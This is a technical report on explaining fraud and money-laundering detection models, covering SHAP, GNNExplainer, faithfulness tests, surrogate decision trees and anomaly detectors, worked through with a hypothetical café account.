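### Explaining a network of accounts

All of these methods list facts about one customer, but some models score the café by the accounts connected to it. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) argues that SHAP cannot express patterns such as fan-out, in which one account spreads money over many others. In its tests on cryptocurrency data, SHAP's leading reasons included the amount, the year and the day of the week. The criticism is slightly overstated, because developers can build an input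 that counts an account's recipients, and SHAP will attribute part of the score to it. The resulting reason would give the number of recipients but not the route the money took.

GNNExplainer, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2019, explains scores from graph neural networks, models that learn from links between accounts. It gives every link around the account being scored a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to preserve the model's result with as few links as possible. It can do the same for the accounts' features. The output is a small diagram of the links that mattered most to the score.

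For the café, the diagram might show only two payments, the wire to Oakline Trading and Oakline's own payment to the suspected account.

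## Do those reasons match what the model computed?

An investigator who sees that diagram, or the reason codes for the café's deposits and wires, can check the listed payments against the bank's records. The check shows whether the café made the payments, but not whether the model used them. The investigator would find the deposits and wires convincing even if the model had scored the café high mainly because its account was 70 days old.

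An explanation is plausible if an expert finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed. If a customer's score came mainly from a flag for accounts that staff had already restricted, a list of reasons that named only rapid wire transfers would be plausible but unfaithful. A list that put the hour of a payment first may be faithful, though no investigator would accept the hour as a reason for suspicion. The difference matters most to validators, who look at a model's reasons to find its faults, because a plausible but unfaithful list would reassure them about a faulty model.

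Researchers have to test whether reasons are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computed, because nobody can judge this just by reading them. They change the cited inputs to see whether the score moves, repeat the calculation to see whether the reasons stay the same, or plant a known cause to see whether the method finds it. A list of reasons can be faithful only relative to a comparison group, and choosing a different group can reverse the list.

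### The same café, another comparison group

When the bank compares the café with its customers in general, the café's deposits just under $10,000 (S) get a credit of 0.35 and its fast outgoing money (P) gets 0.45. The bank could instead compare the café with businesses that normally pay money out fast, such as importers, which score 0.20 on average. The model and the café's score of 0.85 would stay the same.

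| | All customers | Businesses that pay out fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, neither input fixed | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average score, S fixed | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average score, P fixed | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Score, both fixed | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Credit for S | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Credit for P | 0.45 | 0.125 |

In the new group, S adds 0.50 if the method fixes it first and 0.55 if second, an average of 0.525. P adds 0.10 or 0.15, an average of 0.125. The top reason changes from the speed of the money to the size of the deposits. The joint effect of the two inputs shrinks from 0.50 to 0.05, so a bank that prints a combined code for large joint effects would print one with the first group but not the second.

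Neither list is wrong, because one explains why the café scores higher than customers in general and the other explains why it scores higher than fast-paying businesses. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the comparison group as part of what SHAP computes, so different groups give different quantities rather than better or worse estimates of the same one.

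*RelShap* (2026) plays down the choice of reference data, but it compares a model's training data with the full dataset, which normally look alike, and it makes an exception for data that differ substantially. A bank that picks fast-paying businesses as its reference group makes the data differ on purpose, and it may have good reason to. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), for example, compares each anomaly with similar cases so that the explanation reflects its context. But a validator needs to know which group the bank used to test whether the bank's reasons are faithful.

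### Changing the cited inputs

If fast outgoing money (P) explains the café's score, the score should fall when the money stays in the account longer. It falls to 0.05, whereas removing the deposits just under $10,000 lowers it only to 0.15. This supports the list that puts P first.

However, the tester chose the replacements for the café's real values. If they come from the fast-paying businesses, most of the values for P are fast too. The average score then falls only to 0.70 when P changes but to 0.30 when S changes, which supports the list that puts S first. A test that uses the same comparison group as the explanation will therefore tend to confirm that explanation.

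Researchers usually change several inputs at once. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score moves when the tester removes the top inputs, and sufficiency measures how close the score stays to the original when the tester keeps only those. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) used both to test SHAP on models trained with 590,540 card transactions. For a neural network that reads transactions in sequence, the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest did almost no better than a random choice. The explanations were much more reliable for XGBoost, a model made of decision trees. Small differences on such tests mean little, though. Uddin and Aziz cite a finding by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that widely used measures of faithfulness can be about 30% off.

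Changing inputs can also create customers who could not exist. If a tester sets the café's number of wires to zero but leaves the total at $126,000, the model scores an account unlike any in its training data, so the tester learns little about how it scores real ones. Testers can also miss the effect of near-duplicate inputs, such as the 7-day and 30-day versions of P. Either version alone keeps the score at 0.85, so a tester who changes them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The tester should change related inputs together.

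Another test is to remove the top inputs and retrain the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) object in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often need explanations for models they can't access. A bank that buys its monitoring model usually can't retrain it. Even if it could, the test would describe a new model, which may have learned to use other inputs instead.

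### Repeating the calculation

A faithful method should give the same reasons each time someone runs it on the same model and customer. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP often does not. In one of their examples, a neural network rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second run ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

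The reasons change between runs because the software estimates its averages from a small random sample of other customers, here 100, and draws a new sample each time. A larger sample reduces these changes but takes more computing. On one dataset of 45,000 borrowers, a single run over 9,000 cases already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

Hwang and colleagues tested general-purpose versions of SHAP that rely on sampling. Banks with tree-based models can avoid most of this problem by using TreeSHAP, which computes its credits exactly. Uddin and Aziz measured stability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means repeated runs always rank the inputs in the same order. TreeSHAP scored 0.99 on XGBoost, while another version of SHAP scored 0.50 on the sequence network.

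A stable method can still be wrong, since one that always gave the age of the account as the reason would score a perfect 1 for stability. In Uddin and Aziz's tests, SHAP scored 1.00 on a graph neural network, but its explanations of that model were less faithful than those for XGBoost.

#### Comparing different methods

Testers can also run several explanation methods on the same case. Krishna and colleagues compared six, including LIME and a sampling version of SHAP, on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

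Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree in their work. In a separate exercise, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which they would rely on. About a third of the time, they based the choice on which explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% had no principled way to settle disagreements in their own work, but this figure is based on 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two used some measure of faithfulness.

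LIME and SHAP measure different things about the café, so their results can differ and both be correct. Both methods also rely on altered copies of a customer and may share the same faults, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and using explanations as one signal among several. Such training could help if it produces models that are easier to explain. But once developers have trained for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the reasons match what the model computed.

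#### Retraining the model

When banks retrain their models, the reasons may change even if the accuracy doesn't. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models on 77 public datasets with different random seeds. The ranking of inputs by overall importance was unstable in 68% of the datasets.

They also proved that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties). For example, one trained model may rely mostly on the 7-day version of the café's P, and an equally accurate one on the 30-day version. A faithful ranking would differ between the two models, so it wouldn't be stable, which requires the same ranking for both. Ranking the two versions as tied would avoid this conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

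Caraker and colleagues say SHAP computes the right credits for each model. They recommend averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average is stable, but it describes all of those models, and only one of them scored the café. It would help a validator who wants to know which behaviors such models generally pick up, but it would be much less useful as the reason for one alert.

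Grouping related inputs is a simpler remedy for reason codes, because "money leaves quickly" gets the credit whichever version of P the model uses. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this theoretically, showing that credits for groups can succeed where credits for single inputs fail, even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs.

The highest-ranked reasons can be much more stable than the rest. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models to predict credit card defaults. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, but the inputs in the middle of the ranking changed position from model to model. If monitoring models behave the same way, a bank that shows investigators ten reasons should expect the lower ones to change when it retrains its model.

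### Planting a known cause

Real customers' data doesn't include a correct list of reasons to compare the explanation with. Researchers therefore build a model whose workings they know, or create data in which they know who laundered money and how.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a model to make both methods give misleading reasons for its decisions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that dividing age into bands, an ordinary design choice, can lower age's SHAP rank. A bank has little to gain from deceiving its own investigators, but a validator who knows a purchased model only through its explanations could be misled in either way.

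Shahbazi and colleagues used a synthetic dataset from IBM that contains known laundering rings. It has about 5.1 million transactions, of which 5,177 are laundering. They trained three graph neural networks and tested them on the most recent 1.2 million transactions. The best network caught about 70% of the laundering, and about 64% of the transactions it flagged were actually laundering.

They then tested whether GNNExplainer, the method that produces a diagram of important links, could find the rest of a ring. For each type of ring, they took five laundering transactions and had the software rank the surrounding payments by importance. They kept about as many top-ranked payments as the ring contained, then calculated the overlap by dividing the number of payments in both sets by the number in either. If a ring has ten payments and the top ten include five of them, the overlap is 5/15, or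 33%.

For comparison, they ranked the same payments by the network's attention weights, which set how much each neighboring payment counts in its calculation, and also picked payments at random. These are the average overlaps for the best network:

| Type of ring | GNNExplainer | Attention weights | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regular shape | 48.0% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Many accounts pay one | 34.8% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
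| Money spreads out, then comes together | 19.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Money returns to its starting point | 18.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| One account pays many | 16.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Money comes together, then spreads out | 8.1% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Money passes through layers of accounts | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 21.4% | 10.5% | 1.0% |

The abstract compares GNNExplainer's 21.4% with 1.0% for "attention-weight and random baselines", but the 1.0% is for random choice alone. Attention weights reached about half of GNNExplainer's overlap with almost no extra computation, and did better than GNNExplainer on one type of ring. With only five transactions per type, the differences between types are very uncertain. Shahbazi and colleagues left out an eighth type because none of the ring's other payments were within the few links that the network can reach. Counting that type as zero would lower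 GNNExplainer's average to about 19%.

They attribute the 4.1% for layered rings to the same short reach, since on average only 24% of such a ring was close enough for the network to use. But they scored GNNExplainer only against the payments within reach, so the 76% out of reach does not by itself explain why it found so few of the payments within reach.

The larger problem is that overlap with a planted ring doesn't measure agreement with the model's calculation. Suppose the café belongs to a planted ring, but the network flagged its wire because of the currency and the hour. A faithful explanation would leave out the rest of the ring and score zero. A method that always highlighted ring-shaped groups of payments would score well, even if those groups had no effect on the network's output.

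The study's results suggest that the overlap depends heavily on the model. GNNExplainer's average was 11.5% on the weakest network, 14.0% on a larger version of it and 21.4% on the best one. The explanation method was the same each time, so the increase probably reflects what the networks had learned. The low figures therefore don't show whether GNNExplainer missed payments the network used or correctly left out payments it ignored. Deleting the highlighted payments and scoring the transaction again would help distinguish these cases, but Shahbazi and colleagues report no such test.

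### When an irrelevant input comes first

Some critics argue that Shapley credits can mislead even when computed exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva showed that the method can give no credit to an input that affects the result while giving some to an input that makes no difference.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is always 1. If A is 0, the output is −0.5 when B is 0 and 1.5 when B is 1. When both inputs are 1, A alone guarantees the output of 1, and changing B has no effect.

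The average output is 0.75 with neither input fixed, 1 with only A fixed, 1.25 with only B fixed, and 1 with both fixed. A adds 0.25 if the method fixes it first and −0.25 if it fixes it second, so its credit, the average of the two, is 0. B adds 0.50 if fixed first and nothing if fixed second, so its credit is 0.25. The method therefore ranks B, the irrelevant input, above A.

Defenders of SHAP often point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defense based on discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations, and reply that popularity is no substitute for rigor. A better defense is that SHAP's credits correctly describe a comparison with the average case. Learning that A is 1 raises the expected output if B is unknown but lowers it if B is known to be 1, and the two effects cancel. The critics partly accept this defense, and in *The Explanation Game* (2025) they blame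 the averages that SHAP feeds into Shapley's formula, not the formula itself.

So the dispute is mostly about what "important" should mean. But an investigator who sees B at the top of a list will probably assume, wrongly in this example, that a different value of B would have changed the result.

Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing each average with 1 if the fixed inputs guarantee the result and 0 if they don't. A then gets all the credit. In the café's case, only S and P together guarantee a score above the alert threshold of 0.70, so each gets 0.5, whichever businesses the bank compares the café with. This describes an alert that needed both inputs well, but it no longer shows how far the score was above average. For complex models, checking every possible customer takes too long, so the researchers' software checks only a sample, and the result again depends on which sample is chosen.

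They compared the top five inputs under both definitions on 11 datasets, using a scale from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical rankings. The average was between 0.69 and 0.84 for single decision trees, but only 0.05 to 0.43 for boosted trees, which are closer to the models banks use. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" therefore overstates the result. The choice of definition still matters in practice, but these figures don't show how often a real monitoring model ranks an irrelevant input first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of yes-or-no inputs but leaves open how common they are.

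### Predicting how the score would change

A positive credit is not reliable evidence that a little less of the same behavior would have lowered the score, though people readily take it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method that meets two conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the score and the average score, and when a model just adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input's credit must depend only on that input's effect.

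The proof works because the café's credits depend on how the model scores other customers, including some very different from the café. A flexible model could score those customers in many ways without changing its scores for customers similar to the café, so the credit for cash could take any value. Two models can therefore give cash the same credit even though a little more cash raises the café's score in one and lowers it in the other. If a rule uses only the credits to tell these two kinds of model apart, its worst-case rates of correctly identifying each kind add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

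The café's credits are a simple example. A model that just added the two effects would give the same credits, but its score would fall less than the original model's if the money left at a typical customer's pace.

The proof covers the worst case, so SHAP could still work well on models that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used the credits to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the case being explained, including LIME, did much better on some tables of data but failed on others. The proof assumes a flexibility that neural networks have but decision trees don't have in the same form, and the experiments used neural networks, so neither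 directly covers a bank's random forest.

They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered cases. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1% when an input changes by 5%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output can't jump suddenly, as a decision tree's can.

A bank usually asks much narrower questions about one alert, and a single run of the model can answer some of them, such as whether the alert would have been prevented if money had left the account more slowly. For a customer with ten listed reasons, the bank could run all 1,024 combinations of keeping and replacing the ten values. This works even if a vendor keeps its model secret, as long as the bank can submit altered cases. The bank still has to choose the replacement values, but if it records them,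 a validator can try others.

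## Can a simpler stand-in model explain the whole system?

Running the model again on altered versions of the café's data can explain one alert. A validator who has to approve the model also needs to know how it treats the bank's other customers, and reading 100,000 lists of reasons is impractical. The validator can instead study a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the opaque one. Researchers call it a global surrogate if it covers all customers. LIME, by contrast, fits a new formula around each case.

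A global surrogate can give the validator a useful outline of what the model does. But it can match the model's results for nearly every customer while missing half of the alerts. It can even match the results for every customer while using different inputs.

### Building the surrogate

SAS describes the usual procedure. The bank takes the opaque model's training data, replaces the original labels with the model's own output, and trains a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules on the relabeled data. The tree or rules learn to predict the model's output, whether or not the model is right about the customer.

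The café's two-input model shows how the tree grows. Its scores for 1,680 customers range from 0.85 for the 30 with both fast outgoing money (P) and cash deposits just under $10,000 (S) to 0.02 for the 1,400 with neither. A tree limited to one question can test either P or S, and it gives each customer the average score of their group. The training procedure chooses P because it leaves a smaller sum of squared errors, 12.7 compared with 16.1 for S. The resulting tree scores every fast-moving account at 0.25 and every other account at 0.02. This surrogate is easy to read, but it ignores the cash deposits and its scores never reach the alert threshold of 0.70.

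Asking about the deposits too would make this surrogate exact. Real models need far more questions, so developers have to trade accuracy for size. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the trade-off as choosing the surrogate with the smallest value of

error in imitating the model + λ × complexity

The developers set λ. A higher value gives a shorter and cruder tree.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which queries a trained neural network and uses the outputs to grow a decision tree that can stand in for it. The network can score invented cases as well as real ones, so TREPAN need not run out of examples as the tree splits them into smaller groups. Craven and Shavlik reported that their trees imitated the networks closely and were still comprehensible.

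A single decision tree can exactly reproduce the output of any random forest or boosted-tree model for every possible customer, according to a proof by Vidal and Schiffer cited in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). But finding that tree is computationally hard, and it may be far too large to read.

A surrogate tree can be too large to read even when it only approximates the model. In *Towards Responsible AI for Financial Transactions*, Maree, Modal and Omlin (2022) tried to explain a neural network that sorts a Norwegian bank's payments into categories such as groceries and savings. Their surrogate tree matched the network on 95.9% of test transactions but had more than 50,000 nodes. They then grouped the payments by their text and grew a small tree for each group that contained more than one category, for example to separate kindergarten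 fees from property management. Each small tree is readable, but the bank no longer has a single summary of the model.

### A summary for the validation file

SAS recommends explanations of the whole model for documentation and validation, and explanations of single alerts for investigators. A surrogate tree that fits on one page suits the first purpose. The validator can compare its branches with the typologies the bank says it monitors, and with last year's tree after the bank retrains the model. The validator would also notice at once if the tree split first on whether the bank had already restricted the account. The bank can also build a surrogate for a purchased model whose code is secret, because the bank needs only the model's scores. The April 2026 guidance on model risk would allow this as an "interpretability measure", though it does not mention surrogates.

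Public examples of banks using surrogate models are scarce. SAS explains the method but doesn't name a bank that has used it, and no bank seems to have published a surrogate that it showed to a validator or supervisor. Validation files are confidential, so banks may use surrogates more often than is publicly known.

*Tax Evasion Risk Management Using a Hybrid Unsupervised Outlier Detection Method* (2021), from a neighboring field, uses decision trees to describe the outliers that a neural network finds in tax data. It counts these surrogate trees as reliable only if they reproduce every label in the training data. That is a poor standard for a validation file because it excludes readable approximations, and a huge tree that has memorized the data can meet it and still fail on new cases.

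### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. For scores, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(model's score − surrogate's score)² / Σ(model's score − average score)²

A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and the one-question tree has 0.43. *ExplainReduce* (2025) instead reports the average error, so a lower number is better.

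Neither measure accounts for the alert threshold. Suppose a better surrogate matches the model's score for every customer except the 30 like the café, which it scores at 0.65 instead of 0.85. Its R² is 0.95, but at a threshold of 0.70 it raises none of the model's 30 alerts.

For alert decisions, fidelity usually means the share of customers on whom the surrogate and the model agree. This can be even more misleading because alerts are rare. Suppose the model alerts on 500 of 100,000 customers, and the surrogate flags 250 of those and 150 others. The two disagree on 400 customers, so they agree on 99.6%. A surrogate that never raised an alert would agree with the model on 99.5%.

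| Measure | This surrogate | One that never alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across all customers | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Share of the model's 500 alerts reproduced | 50% | 0% |
| Share of the surrogate's alerts that the model also raised | 62.5% | No alerts |
| Share of customers without a model alert whom the surrogate also leaves alone | 99.85% | 100% |

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites researchers who calculate fidelity separately for each class when the classes differ greatly in size. A reviewer of a monitoring model should do the same and ask first for the second and third rows of the table. Overall agreement is informative only when compared with the figure for a surrogate that never alerts. If the bank reports errors in scores, the reviewer should ask for those among customers near or above the threshold.

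Fidelity also varies within a tree. For each end point, *ReasonX* (2026) estimates the chance that the model gives the same output as the tree for customers who land there. With those figures, a validator could rely on a branch that matches the model 95% of the time and ignore one that matches it 55%. The bank should calculate all these numbers on customers it did not use to grow the tree.

### Several surrogates for one model

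A second surrogate could reproduce the other 250 alerts, add 150 wrong ones, and also agree with the model on 99.6% of customers. The first tree might describe structuring and the second money mules. A validator who saw only one of them would have a badly distorted idea of the model and couldn't tell from the fidelity figure.

Surrogates can also differ from one another even when each reproduces most of the alerts. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) notes that trees trained on real outcomes can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular kinds of cases. The same can happen to trees trained on a model's scores.

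The tree can also depend on which customers happen to be sampled. In the café's example, P was clearly a better first question than S. When two questions are nearly tied, a slightly different sample can change which comes first, and everything below it in the tree may change. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that many published surrogates may depend more on the sample used to grow them than on the model. They invent customers, have the model score them, and keep adding more until a new batch would very probably lead to the same question. Near-ties can require enormous batches, so in practice they stop at a limit and accept some instability.

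Whether this matters depends on how the bank uses the tree. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the tree replaces the model, it explains the decisions even if its shape is partly due to chance. If the opaque model still makes the decisions, the explanation has to be reproducible. A validator can check this easily by asking the bank to regrow the tree on several new samples.

### Misleading surrogates

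Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a high-fidelity surrogate can lead people to trust an untrustworthy model. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then showed each of 41 law students either the model itself or one of three surrogates, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

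| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with past jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large. The three surrogates had nearly the same fidelity, and the students' written answers confirmed that they were reacting mainly to whether race and gender appeared. When six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, only one trusted it.

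Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that perfect fidelity doesn't rule this out. If two inputs always have the same value in the data, the model can use one and the surrogate the other, and the two models will still agree on every customer. Banks' data contain many inputs that nearly duplicate each other. For example, a monitoring model might rely on a customer's age while its surrogate relies on how long the customer has held the account.

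In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied surrogates that make a model look fairer than it is. One of their models used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people it placed in that group differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a surrogate that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points, less than half the model's.

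A reviewer can detect this second problem by comparing the model's alert rate for each group of customers with the surrogate's. That check would not reveal a surrogate that matches the model's outputs but relies on different inputs.

The surrogates in both studies were designed to mislead, so the results show that this is possible but not how often it happens. A surrogate can also mislead when nobody intends it to. The training procedure chooses between related inputs based on tiny differences in error, and a developer who has trained ten trees may file the one that looks most sensible.

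### Tests on credit models

The closest thing to supervisory evidence comes from lending. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested explanation tools from seven companies and open-source tools, working with the nonprofit FinRegLab and a team at Stanford. They designed the tests around the rules American lenders must follow, including the 2011 guidance on model risk. The tools rank a model's inputs, as SHAP does, and none was a surrogate tree for the whole model. Blattner and Spiess also use "fidelity" differently, to mean how reliably a tool identifies inputs that matter to the model.

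In the model risk test, each tool selected ten inputs as the most influential in a model of credit card default. The researchers changed all ten in the direction that should lower the predicted risk, then compared the effect with that of changing ten random inputs and ten others closely correlated with the tool's selection. Of 16 selections based on SHAP, 14 had a larger effect than both comparison sets. The two that did not were for XGBoost, which resembles the tree-based models that some banks use for monitoring. Results for other methods were mixed.

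Changing the ten inputs had much less effect on the complex models, which had 652 inputs, than on a simple one with 44. Blattner and Spiess think this is because a complex model spreads its information over many inputs. A surrogate tree with ten questions would probably also leave out much of such a model. They also warn, with medium confidence, that reducing a model to a few main drivers can lose information about how it behaves in atypical situations. This is a serious drawback in monitoring, because banks are looking for atypical accounts.

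These results may not carry over to money laundering. About 15% of the borrowers with known outcomes defaulted, while the monitoring model in the example alerts on 0.5% of customers. Lenders also find out who failed to pay, and launderers change their behavior to avoid detection. Even for lending, Blattner and Spiess could only compare the tools with one another and with the two benchmarks, because nobody knew which inputs were truly important.

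### Disclosing the errors

Supporters of surrogates can accept most of these criticisms. SAS warns customers that a surrogate will not match the model completely, and recommends it only for drawing some general conclusions about the model's logic. *Context-Adaptive Inference* advises developers to flag the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. On this view, an imperfect surrogate does no harm as long as the people using it know where it fails.

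That is a good defense if the disclosure is specific. Suppose the bank sorts the model's 500 alerts by the behavior behind them.

| Behavior | Model's alerts | Reproduced by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits just under $10,000 | 220 | 200 |
| Money passing quickly through an account | 180 | 45 |
| Links to suspected accounts | 100 | 5 |

With this table, the validator can use the tree as a fair summary of the alerts about cash deposits and study the other two groups by another method. If the bank disclosed only that the tree misses half of the alerts, the validator might still conclude that the model mainly detects structuring.

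Disclosing errors doesn't help when the surrogate tree reaches the model's results through different inputs, because there may be no errors to disclose. The validator then has to test the tree's branches on the opaque model. If a branch leads to an alert because money leaves quickly, the validator can take 50 customers from that branch, slow down their outgoing payments in the data, and have the model score them again. If most of the alerts remain, the branch correctly picks out customers whom the model flags but gives the wrong reason.

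## How can a bank explain an anomaly that fits no known pattern?

A high score from a supervised model means that a customer resembles people the bank has reported before. An unsupervised detector has no such examples to learn from, so a high score means only that the customer differs from most others, and does not indicate a particular crime, motive or typology. The investigator has to work out what is unusual about the customer, and then whether there is an innocent reason for it.

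Explanation methods can only help a bank identify what is odd about an anomaly. Most of them list inputs one at a time, which works poorly when each figure is ordinary and only the combination is strange. In such cases, comparing the customer with similar ones is often more useful.

### How the detectors score a customer

An isolation forest measures how many random cuts it takes to separate a customer from everyone else. As *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) explains, each tree picks an input at random, divides the customers at a random value between the lowest and the highest, then repeats this within each group. Two cuts may isolate a café that deposits $900,000 in cash a month, while a typical café needs more than ten. The forest averages the number of cuts over many trees and converts the average into a score, which is close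 to 1 for the customers who are easiest to isolate.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a customer's figures into a few numbers and then estimates the originals from them. Developers train it on ordinary behavior, so it learns which figures usually go together. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between the original and estimated figures. The autoencoder in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* compresses each transaction into eight numbers. It flags a transaction when the error exceeds a threshold, which is set so that about 0.5% of non-laundering transactions will also be flagged.

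Peer-group methods measure how far a customer is from similar ones. *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Lorenz, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions. One measures the distance to the customer's nearest neighbors, and the other checks whether the customer has far fewer others close by than those neighbors do.

None of these calculations involves evidence of crime. The Dutch Banking Association writes that anomalous behavior "frequently turns out not to be suspicious". Even a correct description of the anomaly may not explain its purpose. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* gives the example of an unusually large payment, which could be a wealthy client's ordinary transfer, a theft, or an attempt to hide where money came from.

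### High cash, low card takings

Suppose a bank monitors a group of cafés that take an average of $15,000 a month in cash and $40,000 by card, with standard deviations of $4,000 and $10,000. Busier cafés take more of both, so the two figures have a correlation of 0.9. One café, the Lakeside Café, takes $21,000 in cash, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and $25,000 by card, which is 1.5 below.

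Neither figure is remarkable. If takings follow a normal distribution, about one café in 15 takes at least as much cash as Lakeside, and about one in 15 takes as little by card. But hardly any café does both. The squared Mahalanobis distance captures this by measuring how far a customer is from the average while allowing for inputs that move together. For two inputs it is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

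where a and b are the distances from the average in standard deviations and r is the correlation. For Lakeside, a is 1.5 and b is −1.5, so D² is 8.55/0.19 = 45.

| | Cash | Card | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | $21,000 | $25,000 | 45 |
| A busy café | $21,000 | $55,000 | 2.4 |
| A café with high cash and average card takings | $21,000 | $40,000 | 11.8 |

*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) gives a common cut-off, the value that only 2.5% of normally distributed cases exceed. With two inputs the cut-off is about 7.4, so Lakeside is far above it and the busy café is well below.

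A reason code such as "high cash takings" would apply to both Lakeside and the busy café, so it would not distinguish them. The bank can instead say that Lakeside's cash takings are high while its card takings are low, and that cafés with $21,000 in cash usually take about $53,500 by card. If Lakeside's figures were average a year ago, the investigator can also say that its cash takings rose while its card takings did not.

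Lakeside's D² would be 45 whether the owner was mixing criminal cash with the café's real takings, the card terminal had been broken for two weeks, or the café had started sending its card payments to an account at another bank.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser show how to divide D² among the inputs with the Shapley rule. The credit for cash is

a(a − rb) / (1 − r²) = 1.5 × 2.85 / 0.19 = 22.5

and card takings get the same. On their own, these equal credits would produce two separate reason codes, each naming an ordinary figure. But the method can also calculate how much of D² comes from the pair, which is 42.6 of the 45. Cash and card takings separately account for only 1.2 each. A bank that checks for large joint effects would therefore find the right reason.

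### Blaming the wrong input

A bank can explain an autoencoder's alert by listing the inputs that it rebuilt worst, but an unusual value in one input can also cause errors in others. Suppose an autoencoder compresses the two takings figures into a single number for how busy a café is. Another café has exactly average cash takings of $15,000 but takes only $10,000 by card, three standard deviations below average. The best single number puts both figures 1.5 standard deviations below average, so the autoencoder rebuilds cash as $9,000 and card takings as $25,000. Each is off by 1.5 standard deviations, so cash accounts for half the total error even though the café's cash takings are normal.

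In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) measured how often this happens with principal component analysis, a simpler linear method that also compresses and rebuilds data. The data described 11 features of cars, such as price, weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one value with the highest in the test data and checked whether the explanation identified it. In one trial the altered value was a car's weight, but the largest error was in its engine size.

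The input with the largest error was the altered one in 32% of trials when the replacement was the highest value, and in 27% when it was the lowest. The input with the largest Shapley value, calculated with allowance for correlations between inputs, was the altered one in 48% of trials in both cases. Picking one of the 11 inputs at random would succeed 9% of the time, but the leading reason was still wrong in more than half of the trials. The altered input was among the top three Shapley values in 80% of trials with the highest value and 71% with the lowest. A bank that shows investigators three reasons would therefore mislead them less often than one that shows a single reason.

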